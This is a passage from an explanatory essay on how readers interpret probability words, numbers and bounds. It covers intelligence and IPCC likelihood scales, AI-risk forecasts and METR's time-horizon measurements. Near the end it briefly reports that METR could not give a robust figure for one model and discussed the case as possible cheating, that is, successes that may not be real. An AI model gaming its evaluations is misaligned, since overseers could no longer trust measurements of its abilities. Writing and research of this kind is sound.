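The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret a probability phrase. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, varied an event's severity while taking care not to change how common it was. People read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was severe.

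People may understate a probability out of tact. Teigen reports that doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and that patients often recognise the understatement and adjust for it. Patients who take the doctor literally are misled. People who want to alert the public to a grave danger may instead choose strong language on purpose, and readers who suspect this can adjust downwards.

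When a cautious scientist writes that AI poses "some risk of extinction", some readers will assume the scientist is privately terrified, and others will assume the scientist is exaggerating to get attention. A numerical probability leaves both groups less to guess about.

### Words, numbers or both

Many organisations express probabilities in words and try to fix the meanings with a table. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested how well this works on 924 people, mostly members of the Australian public. Each participant read eight statements from American intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the intended probability. The researchers compared the answers with the official American guidelines, which define "likely", for example, as 55–80%.

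They measured the overlap between the two ranges. Somebody who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the guidelines intend 5–20%, shares 10 of the 19 points that the ranges cover between them, an overlap of 53%. The results depended heavily on where the numbers appeared:

| Presentation | Average overlap with intended range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
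| Table of ranges behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Range in a pop-up over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

The table and the pop-up failed mainly because people didn't use them. Fewer than half of the participants who had a link to the table opened it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight statements. A definition at the back of a report is therefore of very little use. Participants also disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely", which is a problem for a field that often deals with small probabilities.

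Adding numbers to words clearly helps, but that doesn't show whether the words contribute anything. A later online experiment compared three formats among 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. They read an analyst's forecast of how likely it was that half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or would die. The forecast gave the probability as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as the word followed by NATO's range for it (60–90% or 10–40%), or as the range alone. On every measure of agreement, the range alone did as well as the word and range together.

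Among people given only the word, the median estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Half of them had just read NATO's percentages, but their best estimates were no better than those of people who had seen only a list of the words. Many in the group answered exactly 50%, perhaps because they had no idea what number to give, so the medians probably exaggerate how similar the two words sound. Even without those answers, estimates based on the words were less accurate than estimates based on the ranges.

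If a writer uses both a word and a number, the order may matter. *Understanding 'Unlikely (20% Likelihood)' or '20% Likelihood (Unlikely)' Outcomes* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) re-examined the habit of treating "unlikely" as "never", using geological hazards. People still favoured extreme outcomes when a number followed the word, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)". That is a reason to print the number first, so that readers see it before the word shapes their expectations, although there is much less evidence on order than on the value of including a number.

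A word can change how readers interpret a number, even when both are accurate. Teigen cites a study in which people rated complications that affect 2 in 1,000 patients as worse when they were labelled "high risk" than when they were labelled "low risk". Readers may also misinterpret the range in "likely (55–80%)" as the writer's uncertainty about this particular event, when it is the definition of "likely".

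The format also affects the writer's credibility. *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) found that when an "unlikely" event happened, forecasters lost the least credibility if they had given a number, whether a single figure or a range. Collins and Mandel found the same when an event given a low probability happened, but the effect reversed when the event didn't happen, and it disappeared for high-probability forecasts. Numbers seem to protect forecasters mainly when an improbable event happens, which is when readers are most inclined to accuse them of having said it wouldn't.

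### What a percentage refers to

Even an exact percentage can be misread if the writer doesn't state what it is a percentage of. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three in ten of the days that follow conditions like today's. New York was the only city where a majority chose this answer. In the European cities, people most often chose the answer that it will rain for 30% of the time, followed by the answer that it will rain over 30% of the area.

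A reader might take "a 12% chance of losing control of AI" to mean that 12% of AI systems will escape control, or that 12% of experts expect them to. Meteorologists can define a chance of rain by counting similar days, but there is no record of similar worlds to count. A writer can instead explain the figure with a comparison: "I think this is about as probable as drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 12 of them red." One such comparison near the start of a long text is enough.

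### Does a number claim too much?

The usual objection to numbers, made by critics of p(doom) among others, is that they imply knowledge nobody has. Organisations that prefer words often give the same reason, and Wintle and colleagues quote one worry about an "illusion of rigor". The psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten turned the objection into a sensible rule, called the congruence principle, that a statement should be only as precise as its subject allows.

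This rules out "12.4%" but not "5–25%". A range can be as vague as a word, but readers can see how vague it is. Giving a range need not make a forecast look weak, either. In experiments on weather and climate forecasts, people trusted a range more than a single predicted value, apparently because they knew that such things are hard to predict. One intelligence unit in Canada put tenths after the words in its reports for eight years, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because they thought the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them, and the numbers drew more attention to the judgements the analysts were making.

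People often think that every value in a range is equally probable, and treat an outcome just outside it as a plain miss. Someone without the evidence to say 12% may also lack the evidence to say 5–25%.

The complaint that a forecast is groundless applies just as much to "unlikely", which rests on the same thin evidence as a range and which readers will turn into some number of their own. Using a range works well against false precision but doesn't make up for a lack of evidence, so a writer who can't defend even a wide range should say that they have no estimate.

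### How language models read probability words

Many people now first read a forecast in a chatbot's summary, so it matters how language models interpret probability words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a percentage for each of eleven expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher percentages. The widest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. When a model calls something "unlikely", a human reader will tend to infer a slightly lower probability than the model assigns to the word.

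They also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the starting number, while Llama 3 8B missed by almost 28. Llama 3 8B and three other small models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time. A summary that replaces a percentage with a word may therefore lose little or nearly all of the information in the percentage, depending on which model writes it and which one reads it.

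Petridis and colleagues tested the words without context, and context makes the problem worse. They cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models read the same phrase as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. People do this too, but much less.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities people assign to 115 phrases, then fitted a separate value to each phrase based on whether GPT-4o's answers were correct when it used that phrase. On a set of science questions, the fitted value was 36% for "very likely" and 68% for "almost certain", compared with 85% and 92% for people.

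Those figures reflect GPT-4o's record on one set of questions. They don't show what it would say the words mean, and the study's title blurs the difference. The fitted value for "likely" was zero, and nobody uses the word to mean that. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, a chatbot's "very likely" is no guide to how often it is right until somebody has checked.

### Applying this to the worked example

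The evidence supports printing a figure whenever the writer has one in mind and readers might act on the claim or later judge the writer by it. If a single figure feels too exact, the writer should give a range and say what it means. A probability word may follow the number but shouldn't replace it. Words alone will do for passing remarks in which the degree of probability doesn't matter, and for events whose probability the writer can't estimate at all.

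The writer in the worked example put the chance of losing control of AI at 12% overall, 20% if AI research is mostly automated by 2030, and 4% if it isn't. In Kent's vocabulary, 12% and 4% would both be "almost certainly not", and 20% would be "probably not". Her main point is that loss of control is five times as probable if research is mostly automated, but Kent's terms would reduce this to the difference between two phrases that both sound reassuring. Kent warned that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would "convey a much more negative attitude than you intend", and all three of her figures are below 30%.

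She should therefore keep the numbers. Suppose she would find anything from 5% to 25% reasonable for the overall figure. She could write: "I think there is about a 12% chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040, and about an 88% chance that they don't. This is a personal judgement, and on another day I might have said anything from 5% to 25%." She can give the 20% and the 4% in the next sentence, each with its condition. If she shortened the range to "12% (5–25%)", some readers would mistake it for a confidence interval calculated from data.

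## Using a fixed likelihood scale, as the IPCC does

A writer working alone can choose a number for each claim, but an organisation with hundreds of authors also has to make sure they all mean the same thing by "likely". The IPCC has issued rules on this since 2000, and researchers have tested its terms on readers in 24 countries and on its own authors.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules that the IPCC used for that report and again for its Sixth.

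### From evidence to probability

The procedure has three steps, and a team of authors goes only as far as its evidence allows.

IPCC authors first judge the evidence for a finding separately from the level of agreement about it. Evidence is "limited", "medium" or "robust", and is usually robust when several independent lines of good research support the same finding. Agreement is "low", "medium" or "high", and refers to agreement across the whole scientific community, not just among the authors. A few weak studies may all give the same result, so consistent findings don't guarantee either robust evidence or high agreement.

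In the second step, the team combines the two judgements into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this, and two teams could reach different levels from the same pair of judgements. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports that and assigns no level of confidence. Confidence isn't meant to be a probability, although under the previous rules "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right.

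The third step is to add a probability, but only if statistics, models or the views of experts can supply one. As Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues (2011) explain in *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties*, a team should normally have high confidence in a finding before giving its probability. It can then leave the confidence unstated. A team that gives a probability with less confidence has to say so. The authors can use a number or one of these terms:

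| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges nest inside each other. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain". It is in effect a lower bound, "at least 66%". Readers can mistake it for an estimate, as they do with other bounds, because they will assume that authors who meant 95% would have written "very likely".

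Where they have enough information, authors should give a more precise range or a full probability distribution instead of a term. They also shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. The amount they should report depends on what they know about the quantity:

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is poorly understood or can't be measured | Evidence and agreement only |
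| Whether it will rise or fall, but not by how much | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, and the assumptions |
| A range for it | A probability for the range, if possible; otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | That probability, and perhaps those of the alternatives |
| Its full distribution | The distribution, or several percentiles from it |

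Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that teams tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. Sherman Kent's colleagues would have discovered their disagreement over "serious possibility" this way. Mastrandrea and colleagues also recommend that each chapter contain a "traceable account" explaining how the team got from the evidence to its finding.

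Because the IPCC has used the same terms for decades, readers can follow a finding from one report to the next. In 2007, it said rising greenhouse gas concentrations had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. In 2021, it called human influence on warming unequivocal, with no likelihood term, because its rules allow authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

### Conditions and improbable disasters

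When one finding depends on another, authors should judge the certainty of each and report them separately. An engineer might write that a dam is very unlikely to fail, but that if it did, a flood in the valley would be virtually certain. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this particularly for serious outcomes that are almost certain to follow from an uncertain cause. If the engineer gave only one term for the whole chain, it would be "very unlikely", and people in the valley would not learn how likely a flood is if the dam fails.

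Likelihood terms are harder to combine than numbers. Suppose A is "likely", and B is "likely" if A happens. The probability of both could be as low as 0.66 × 0.66, or 44%, which is "about as likely as not". With a third "likely" step, it could be as low as 29%, which is "unlikely". Many arguments about AI risk have more than three steps, so writers need to use numbers.

Authors should also describe the extremes of a distribution, with numbers where possible, because a very damaging outcome can matter even if its probability is low. If they give a range, they should explain what determines its ends and, where appropriate, the probability that the true value falls outside it. As background to this advice, *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes how the 2007 report left the rapid flow of ice sheets out of its assessment and merely noted the omission. A levee built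 for the middle of the sea-level projections is very different from one built for the top.

### How readers interpret the terms

Psychologists began testing the scale on the 2007 report. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences from the report, some of them altered, and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each term.

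Among participants without numbers in the sentence, 53% of best estimates fell outside the official ranges. Printing the numbers reduced this to 41%. The medians show the direction of the errors:

| Term | Official range | Median without numbers in the sentence | Median with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
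| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

People mostly read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. At least half of the readers who weren't shown the numerical ranges took "very unlikely" to mean 33% or more, which should worry anyone who writes about small risks. The median estimate was still too high when the range was printed beside the words. The sentences' wording may have been part of the problem, because the researchers had made four of them by replacing "likely" with "unlikely". Readers had to work out, for instance, what it means for heat waves to be very unlikely *not* to become more frequent.

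Budescu and colleagues also gave some participants narrower ranges than the official ones, such as a range of ten percentage points for "likely". These participants' lowest and highest values both fell within the official range 39% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw the full range. A team with good evidence can therefore help its readers by writing "likely (80–90%)".

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a larger follow-up study, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. In every sample, people again read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's, rising to only 40% when people were given the numbers. Agreement rose most for the most extreme terms, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely"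 and from 19% to 37% for "very likely".

Wintle and colleagues had much better results with the American intelligence guidelines. When the numerical range followed each phrase, 82% of best estimates fell within it. The studies differ in several ways, but one probable reason is that the American ranges are closer to ordinary usage. "Very unlikely" means 5–20% in the American guidelines and 0–10% in the IPCC's. Budescu thinks the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are too narrow and too near the ends of the scale.

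Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used American participants' answers to set new ranges that matched what people already mean by the words. They then applied these ranges to answers from Australian and British participants in the 24-country study. About 40% of the answers fell in the new ranges, compared with 26% in the IPCC's. The IPCC would gain about as much by printing its numbers in every sentence. But Ho and colleagues only rescored existing answers, so the comparison doesn't show how people would respond to a report that used the new scale.

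Translation adds further errors. In *Lost in translation*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) compared 110 psychology students in London with 84 in Jinan, China, and then, in a second study, 80 visitors to Hyde Park with 105 visitors to a park in Jinan. Both Chinese groups gave a median of 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely". Only 37% of the London students and 6% of the Jinan students gave numbers that put all seven terms in the right order. In the second study, however, the Chinese visitors came closer than the British to the IPCC's meaning of "very unlikely".

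The Chinese version of the 2007 IPCC report translated "unlikely" with a word that literally means "impossible". About half of the Chinese students took it to mean a probability of zero. English speakers can misread the terms too. One woman in Hyde Park was overheard saying she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive.

### How IPCC authors interpret them

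Even many of the scientists who write IPCC reports depart from the official meanings of the likelihood terms. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed scientists working on the Sixth Assessment Report and its special reports, asking what range of probabilities best fitted "likely" and "very unlikely" when each was combined with high or medium confidence.

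| Finding described as | Authors' ranges that fell inside the official one |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This test is strict, since an author who answered "60–90%" for "likely" would fail it, although the IPCC describes its boundaries as "fuzzy". More troublingly, authors moved both ends of their range towards 50% when a finding had only medium confidence. So they treated "very unlikely (medium confidence)" as more probable than "very unlikely (high confidence)", although the official range is the same for both.

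Use of the rules also varies by discipline. Among physical scientists, only 16 of whom answered the question, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers. One participant asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

Kause and colleagues also cite interviews in which IPCC authors said they used the terms differently from one another and asked for clearer guidance. Some blamed a lack of time, and some teams added the uncertainty terms only after most of the text was written. One wondered where established fact ends and "very high confidence" begins. Others had accidentally used "likely" in its everyday sense, which readers can't distinguish from the official one.

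The authors' choices also affect which findings reach policymakers. In the special reports of 2018 and 2019, low-certainty findings were fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summaries. Interviewees said that space was short and that governments could ask why a summary mentioned something its authors had little confidence in. Leaving these findings out conflicts with the advice on improbable disasters, since the evidence for such outcomes is often weak.

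Governments approve each summary line by line and can use the official vocabulary as a bargaining tool. *Uncertainty* describes the 2021 session, where Saudi Arabia's delegate repeatedly objected to statements without numbers and to words outside the official scale, such as "dominant". The chapter presents these objections partly as a way to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings. Germany's delegate, by contrast, asked why the authors called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean instead of stating it as a fact. The authors replied that natural variability could hide the difference for a while.

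### What confidence adds to likelihood

Authors disagree about whether confidence and likelihood measure different things. Some treat them as interchangeable and use "very high confidence" in place of "very likely" when they have no numbers. Others use a likelihood term to report a result, often from a model, and treat confidence as a separate judgement of how far to trust that result. Under the second view, authors can report a 95% probability from a model in which they have little confidence.

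The official rules support the second view by forbidding authors to read confidence as a probability. But a reader who has to act on a finding needs some way to use both its likelihood and its confidence level. If a flood is "very unlikely" with medium confidence, a town still has to decide whether to prepare for a 10% chance or a higher one.

The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed an answer, which *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* explains and criticises. A team writing a report would take all the probability distributions that the evidence might support and sort them by plausibility. The most plausible ones would give a narrow range of probabilities, held with medium confidence. Adding less plausible ones would widen the range and raise the confidence. The team might write that the chance of extreme warming is 0–10% with medium confidence, and 0–20%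 with high confidence. The town could use the wider range if a mistake would be costly.

A team can usually be more confident by being less precise, which the IPCC's current terms obscure. Ranking probability distributions would make this clearer, but *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that the method needs information that climate scientists don't have. For most quantities, nobody has produced a set of distributions that takes all the evidence into account, and there is no accepted way to rank them. AI forecasters are in a worse position, but an individual can borrow the idea informally by giving a narrow range and a wider one, and saying how sure they are of each.

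### The next IPCC report and other scales

The IPCC is working on its Seventh Assessment Report. It prepared *Background material* (2026) for workshops in Reading, England, that February, including one on assessment methods. The IPCC (2026) then opened the first draft of the physical science volume to expert review from August to October. Researchers are still suggesting changes to the IPCC's uncertainty guidance. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, for example, proposes basing confidence in findings about climate policy on systematic reviews, because teams now often rely on expert judgement that others cannot replicate. Anyone who quotes a likelihood term from the new report should check that report's own table, in case the ranges have changed.

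Other organisations attach different numbers to the same words. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted the IPCC's scale but removed the overlaps, so its "likely" stops where "very likely" starts. NATO uses a simpler scale with five terms.

| Scale | "Likely" | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | 0–33% |
| EFSA | 66–90% | 10–33% |
| NATO | 60–90% | 10–40% |
| American intelligence | 55–80% | 20–45% |

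An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 58% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". A 12% chance is "unlikely" on the first three scales but "very unlikely" on the American one. EFSA's approach is better than the IPCC's for most purposes because its ranges don't overlap, which makes it clear whether "likely" includes 95%. Even so, Ho and colleagues note that few organisations have tested their scales on people.

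### Two AI claims on the IPCC's scale

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an IPCC report on AI. It is written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of many governments. The first edition, published in January 2025, described a wide split over loss of control. Some experts found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it severe enough to justify attention. Describing the split was more honest than inventing a consensus, but readers can't tell whether the experts who thought it likely meant 55% or 95%.

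The IPCC's procedure works well for an AI claim with good data behind it. Suppose three independent teams test an AI system on randomly chosen programming tasks that take an expert an hour. Their results agree, and the system completes 110 of the 200 tasks. The evidence is robust and agreement is high, so the teams can assign a probability. The success rate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48–62%. If the teams had no reason beforehand to favour one rate over another, there is about a 92% chance that the true rate on such tasks is above half. They could write: "It is very likely (about 92%) that the system can complete more than half of one-hour programming tasks of this kind."

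The "very likely" applies only to the tasks the teams sampled. Whether the system would do as well inside a company is a separate question, because the work there may involve unclear instructions and old code that the tests left out. If nobody has measured this, the teams should say that the evidence is limited and not give a probability.

The IPCC's scale is harder to apply to the worked example, in which the writer put the chance of losing control of AI by 2040 at 12% (20% if AI research is mostly automated by 2030, 4% if it isn't). The evidence is limited, since nothing of the kind has happened, and agreement is low. Under the IPCC's rules, a team would normally report only that and leave out all three probabilities.

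The IPCC's likelihood terms would hide the differences between them, much as Kent's did. Both 12% and 20% are "unlikely", and 4% is "very unlikely", a range that falls within "unlikely". Her 50% chance that AI research is mostly automated by 2030 would be "about as likely as not", but only if she reached even odds by weighing the evidence. If she chose 50% because she has no idea, she should say that instead.

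She can keep the separation between evidence and probability without the rule that removes her numbers. The IPCC needs strict rules because each report speaks for a whole team and, in its summary, for governments too. Her estimate is openly her own. She should also avoid adding "low confidence" to it, because the IPCC's own authors moved their ranges towards 50% when a finding had only medium confidence. For a 12% risk, that would make a caveat sound like a louder alarm. It is clearer to say what is missing, in a sentence after the number:

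"There is little direct evidence, because people have never lost control of AI, and well-informed people give figures from 2% to over 90%."

A panel of AI experts would have more trouble than she does. If its members' estimates range from 2% to over 90%, an agreed "unlikely" would be a negotiated compromise that several members privately reject. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise teams to decide early where to describe a range of views instead of one collective finding. For the probability of an AI catastrophe, a panel should publish each member's estimate and reasons, with all the estimates covering the same event, date and condition. It can save the likelihood scale for narrower questions where members share enough evidence to agree.

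## Stating a minimum or a maximum

A panel that can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is at least 5%, and a test that is too easy for an AI system can still show a minimum for its ability. Although bounds like these look cautious because they claim less than an estimate would, readers infer more from them than they literally mean, including roughly where the true value lies and whether it is large or small.

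### What readers infer from a single limit

"At least 1.5 degrees of warming" is true whether the warming is 1.6 degrees or 6. In his review, Teigen argues from Grice's maxim of quantity that people expect a value fairly close to the limit, such as 1.7 degrees.

"At least" also suggests that the value is large. If prices for a product run from $100 to $150, "at least $100" makes it sound expensive and "less than $150" makes it sound affordable, although $100 is the lower number. A reader of "at least a 10% chance of catastrophe" may conclude that the chance is about 10% and that 10% is alarmingly high. If the writer's own estimate is 30%, this reader is alarmed by a figure only a third as large as the writer's.

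Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, ran three experiments on climate forecasts that gave only a minimum or a maximum probability. Teigen describes one task in which some participants read that a glacier had an "over 30% chance" of shrinking to half its present size, and others read that the chance was "under 50%". When asked to suggest reasons, the "over 30%" group mostly explained why the ice would melt, while the "under 50%" group mostly explained why the melting would slow down. A 40% chance fits both statements, but the one with the lower number drew more attention to the loss of the ice.

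People also treat a single limit as a sign of change. When they are told that tomorrow's temperature will be "above" some figure, they expect a warmer day than today. Hohle and Teigen found that giving only a minimum or a maximum for a probability can similarly suggest that a risk is rising or falling.

The writer in the worked example, who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 12%, could truthfully call it "over 10%" or "under 15%". Writing "over 10%" would lead readers to think about how control might fail, and perhaps to suppose that the risk has grown since she last wrote, while "under 15%" would lead them to think about what might prevent that failure. If she wrote "over 10%" one year and "under 15%" the next, she might also appear to have changed her mind. People see experts as more consistent when they revise one "more than" estimate to another than when they switch to "less than".

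Upper limits need particular care because writers use "less than" far less often than "more than". Readers are used to phrases like "more than 30 papers" and can take them as rough counts, but "less than 40 papers" sounds like a criticism because it implies that somebody expected 40. A scientist who says "less than 5%" may only be correcting someone's exaggerated figure, but if a journalist quotes the answer without the question that prompted it, the scientist seems to be dismissing the danger.

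### "At least", "more than" and bare numbers

"At least 10%" includes 10%, unlike "more than 10%". The difference matters when many answers are round numbers, as in the AI Impacts surveys. It is less clear which phrase sounds more cautious. In studies that Teigen reviews, people gave narrower ranges with "at least" and "at most" than with "more than" and "less than" when the quantity was fixed but imperfectly known, such as the distance between two cities. For air fares, which vary, "at least" and "at most" gave the wider ranges. A writer should choose the phrase according to whether the number itself is included.

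Even when both phrases are left out, some readers take a plain number as a minimum. Mandel and Kelly (2024) tested this in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, using the forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians in three experiments with 902, 431 and 755 people. Participants read, for example, that it was "likely" that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die, and then estimated the exact number. If "half" means exactly half, both versions should produce estimates of about 500 survivors. Instead, people expected more survivors when half were likely to survive than when half were likely to die, as they would if "half" meant "at least half". "Unlikely" had the opposite effect.

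Answers that fitted "at least half" don't appear to be mistakes. Participants who gave them were no more likely to contradict themselves in the two experiments that tested this, and they tended to be better with numbers in two of the three experiments.

Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, found far fewer readers of this kind. They showed 91 people a bar chart of test results and a prediction, such as that a computer battery was likely to last 2.5 hours, then asked what the speaker meant:

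| Meaning chosen | Battery will last 2.5 hours | Jeans will shrink by 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| About this much | 70% | 84% |
| At least this much | 21% | 10% |
| At most this much | 9% | 7% |

Another 109 people had to choose which of three such statements was most likely to come true. Anyone who understood the numbers as minimums should have picked the lowest, since a battery that lasts 2.5 hours has also lasted at least 2. But 88% picked the middle value for the battery, and 95% did for the jeans.

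Differences between the studies could explain their results. Juanchich and colleagues asked people directly what a number meant and showed them charts with an obvious peak, which makes "about" the natural reading. Mandel and Kelly inferred the meaning from estimates of deaths and survivors, with no chart to suggest a middle value. Writing about AI risk is usually closer to the second study, because readers seldom see the distribution behind a number. A writer who gives a best estimate should therefore put "about" in front of it, even where the word seems unnecessary.

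### How METR measures a time horizon

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Knowing how METR calculates time horizons helps explain what "at least" meant.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts an AI agent will complete half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure when the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

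METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, using estimates for tasks without reliable human times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, H is the time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the formula gives 50%. With an invented horizon of 2 hours and b = 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

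The 50% is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR needs tasks on both sides of the horizon to locate it. The newsletter Understanding AI explained in April 2026 that METR can bracket a model's ability by using a mix of tasks the model can solve and harder ones it can't. If a model solves many of the hardest tasks, there are few failures to show where its success rate falls, and results on easier tasks strongly affect where the curve crosses 50%.

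In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that its curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which tend to flatten it. For recent models, METR estimated that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. In another note, on the measure's limitations, METR adds that improving at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon because the curve has only two adjustable numbers.

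### What "at least 16 hours" meant

The Mythos estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so each of those tasks accounts for 20 percentage points of the success rate in that range. METR therefore gave no precise figure for this range and added a notice to its website: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

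"At least" thus marked the point where the test stopped giving reliable answers. A reader who knows some statistics could easily take "at least 16 hours" to mean that METR was 95% sure of 16 hours or more, but the lower end of METR's interval was 8.5 hours, about half the headline figure. Similarly, if a kitchen scale is unreliable above 5 kg and the needle swings past that mark, the cook may write "at least 5 kg", although the bag could weigh 4.8 kg.

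The top of the interval, 55 hours, was even less reliable. According to METR's March note, none of the tasks in its suite took longer than 30 hours, so the 55-hour figure came from extending the curve beyond the longest task.

The interval also leaves out some errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) examined METR's practice of treating the human time for each task as exactly known. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The data therefore support a statement about how fast AI is improving better than one about a particular model's time horizon.

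Even an exact number of hours would be hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for an AI hardly changed across tasks of 2 to 30 minutes but rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

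### How others repeated the figure

The Decoder and Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* kept "at least", the interval and the reason for both. *Claude Mythos Breaks the Ruler*, in the newsletter AI Fire, opened by reporting that Mythos had "just hit a predicted 16-hour task horizon", which turns the bound into an estimate. Further down, it restored "at least" and explained that the model could not necessarily work alone for 16 hours. Readers who stopped at the opening would have known that METR's test was nearing the limit of what it could measure, but not that this was why the number was 16.

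METR sometimes publishes no bound. Metavert reports that in June 2026 METR said it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and discusses the case under the heading of cheating. If a model's successes may not be real, even a stated minimum may be too high, so a short explanation is more useful than a number.

### What longer tasks added

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts that show how quickly the old test became too easy to measure the best models. In January 2026 she predicted a best time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast was much too conservative. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and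 the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would be "over 100 hours" by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

Cotra's "over 100 hours" was a personal forecast, although it looks like the same kind of claim as METR's "at least 16 hours", which described the limit of a test. Cotra made the difference clear by writing "I'd guess" and by saying that her colleagues might struggle to build hard enough tasks.

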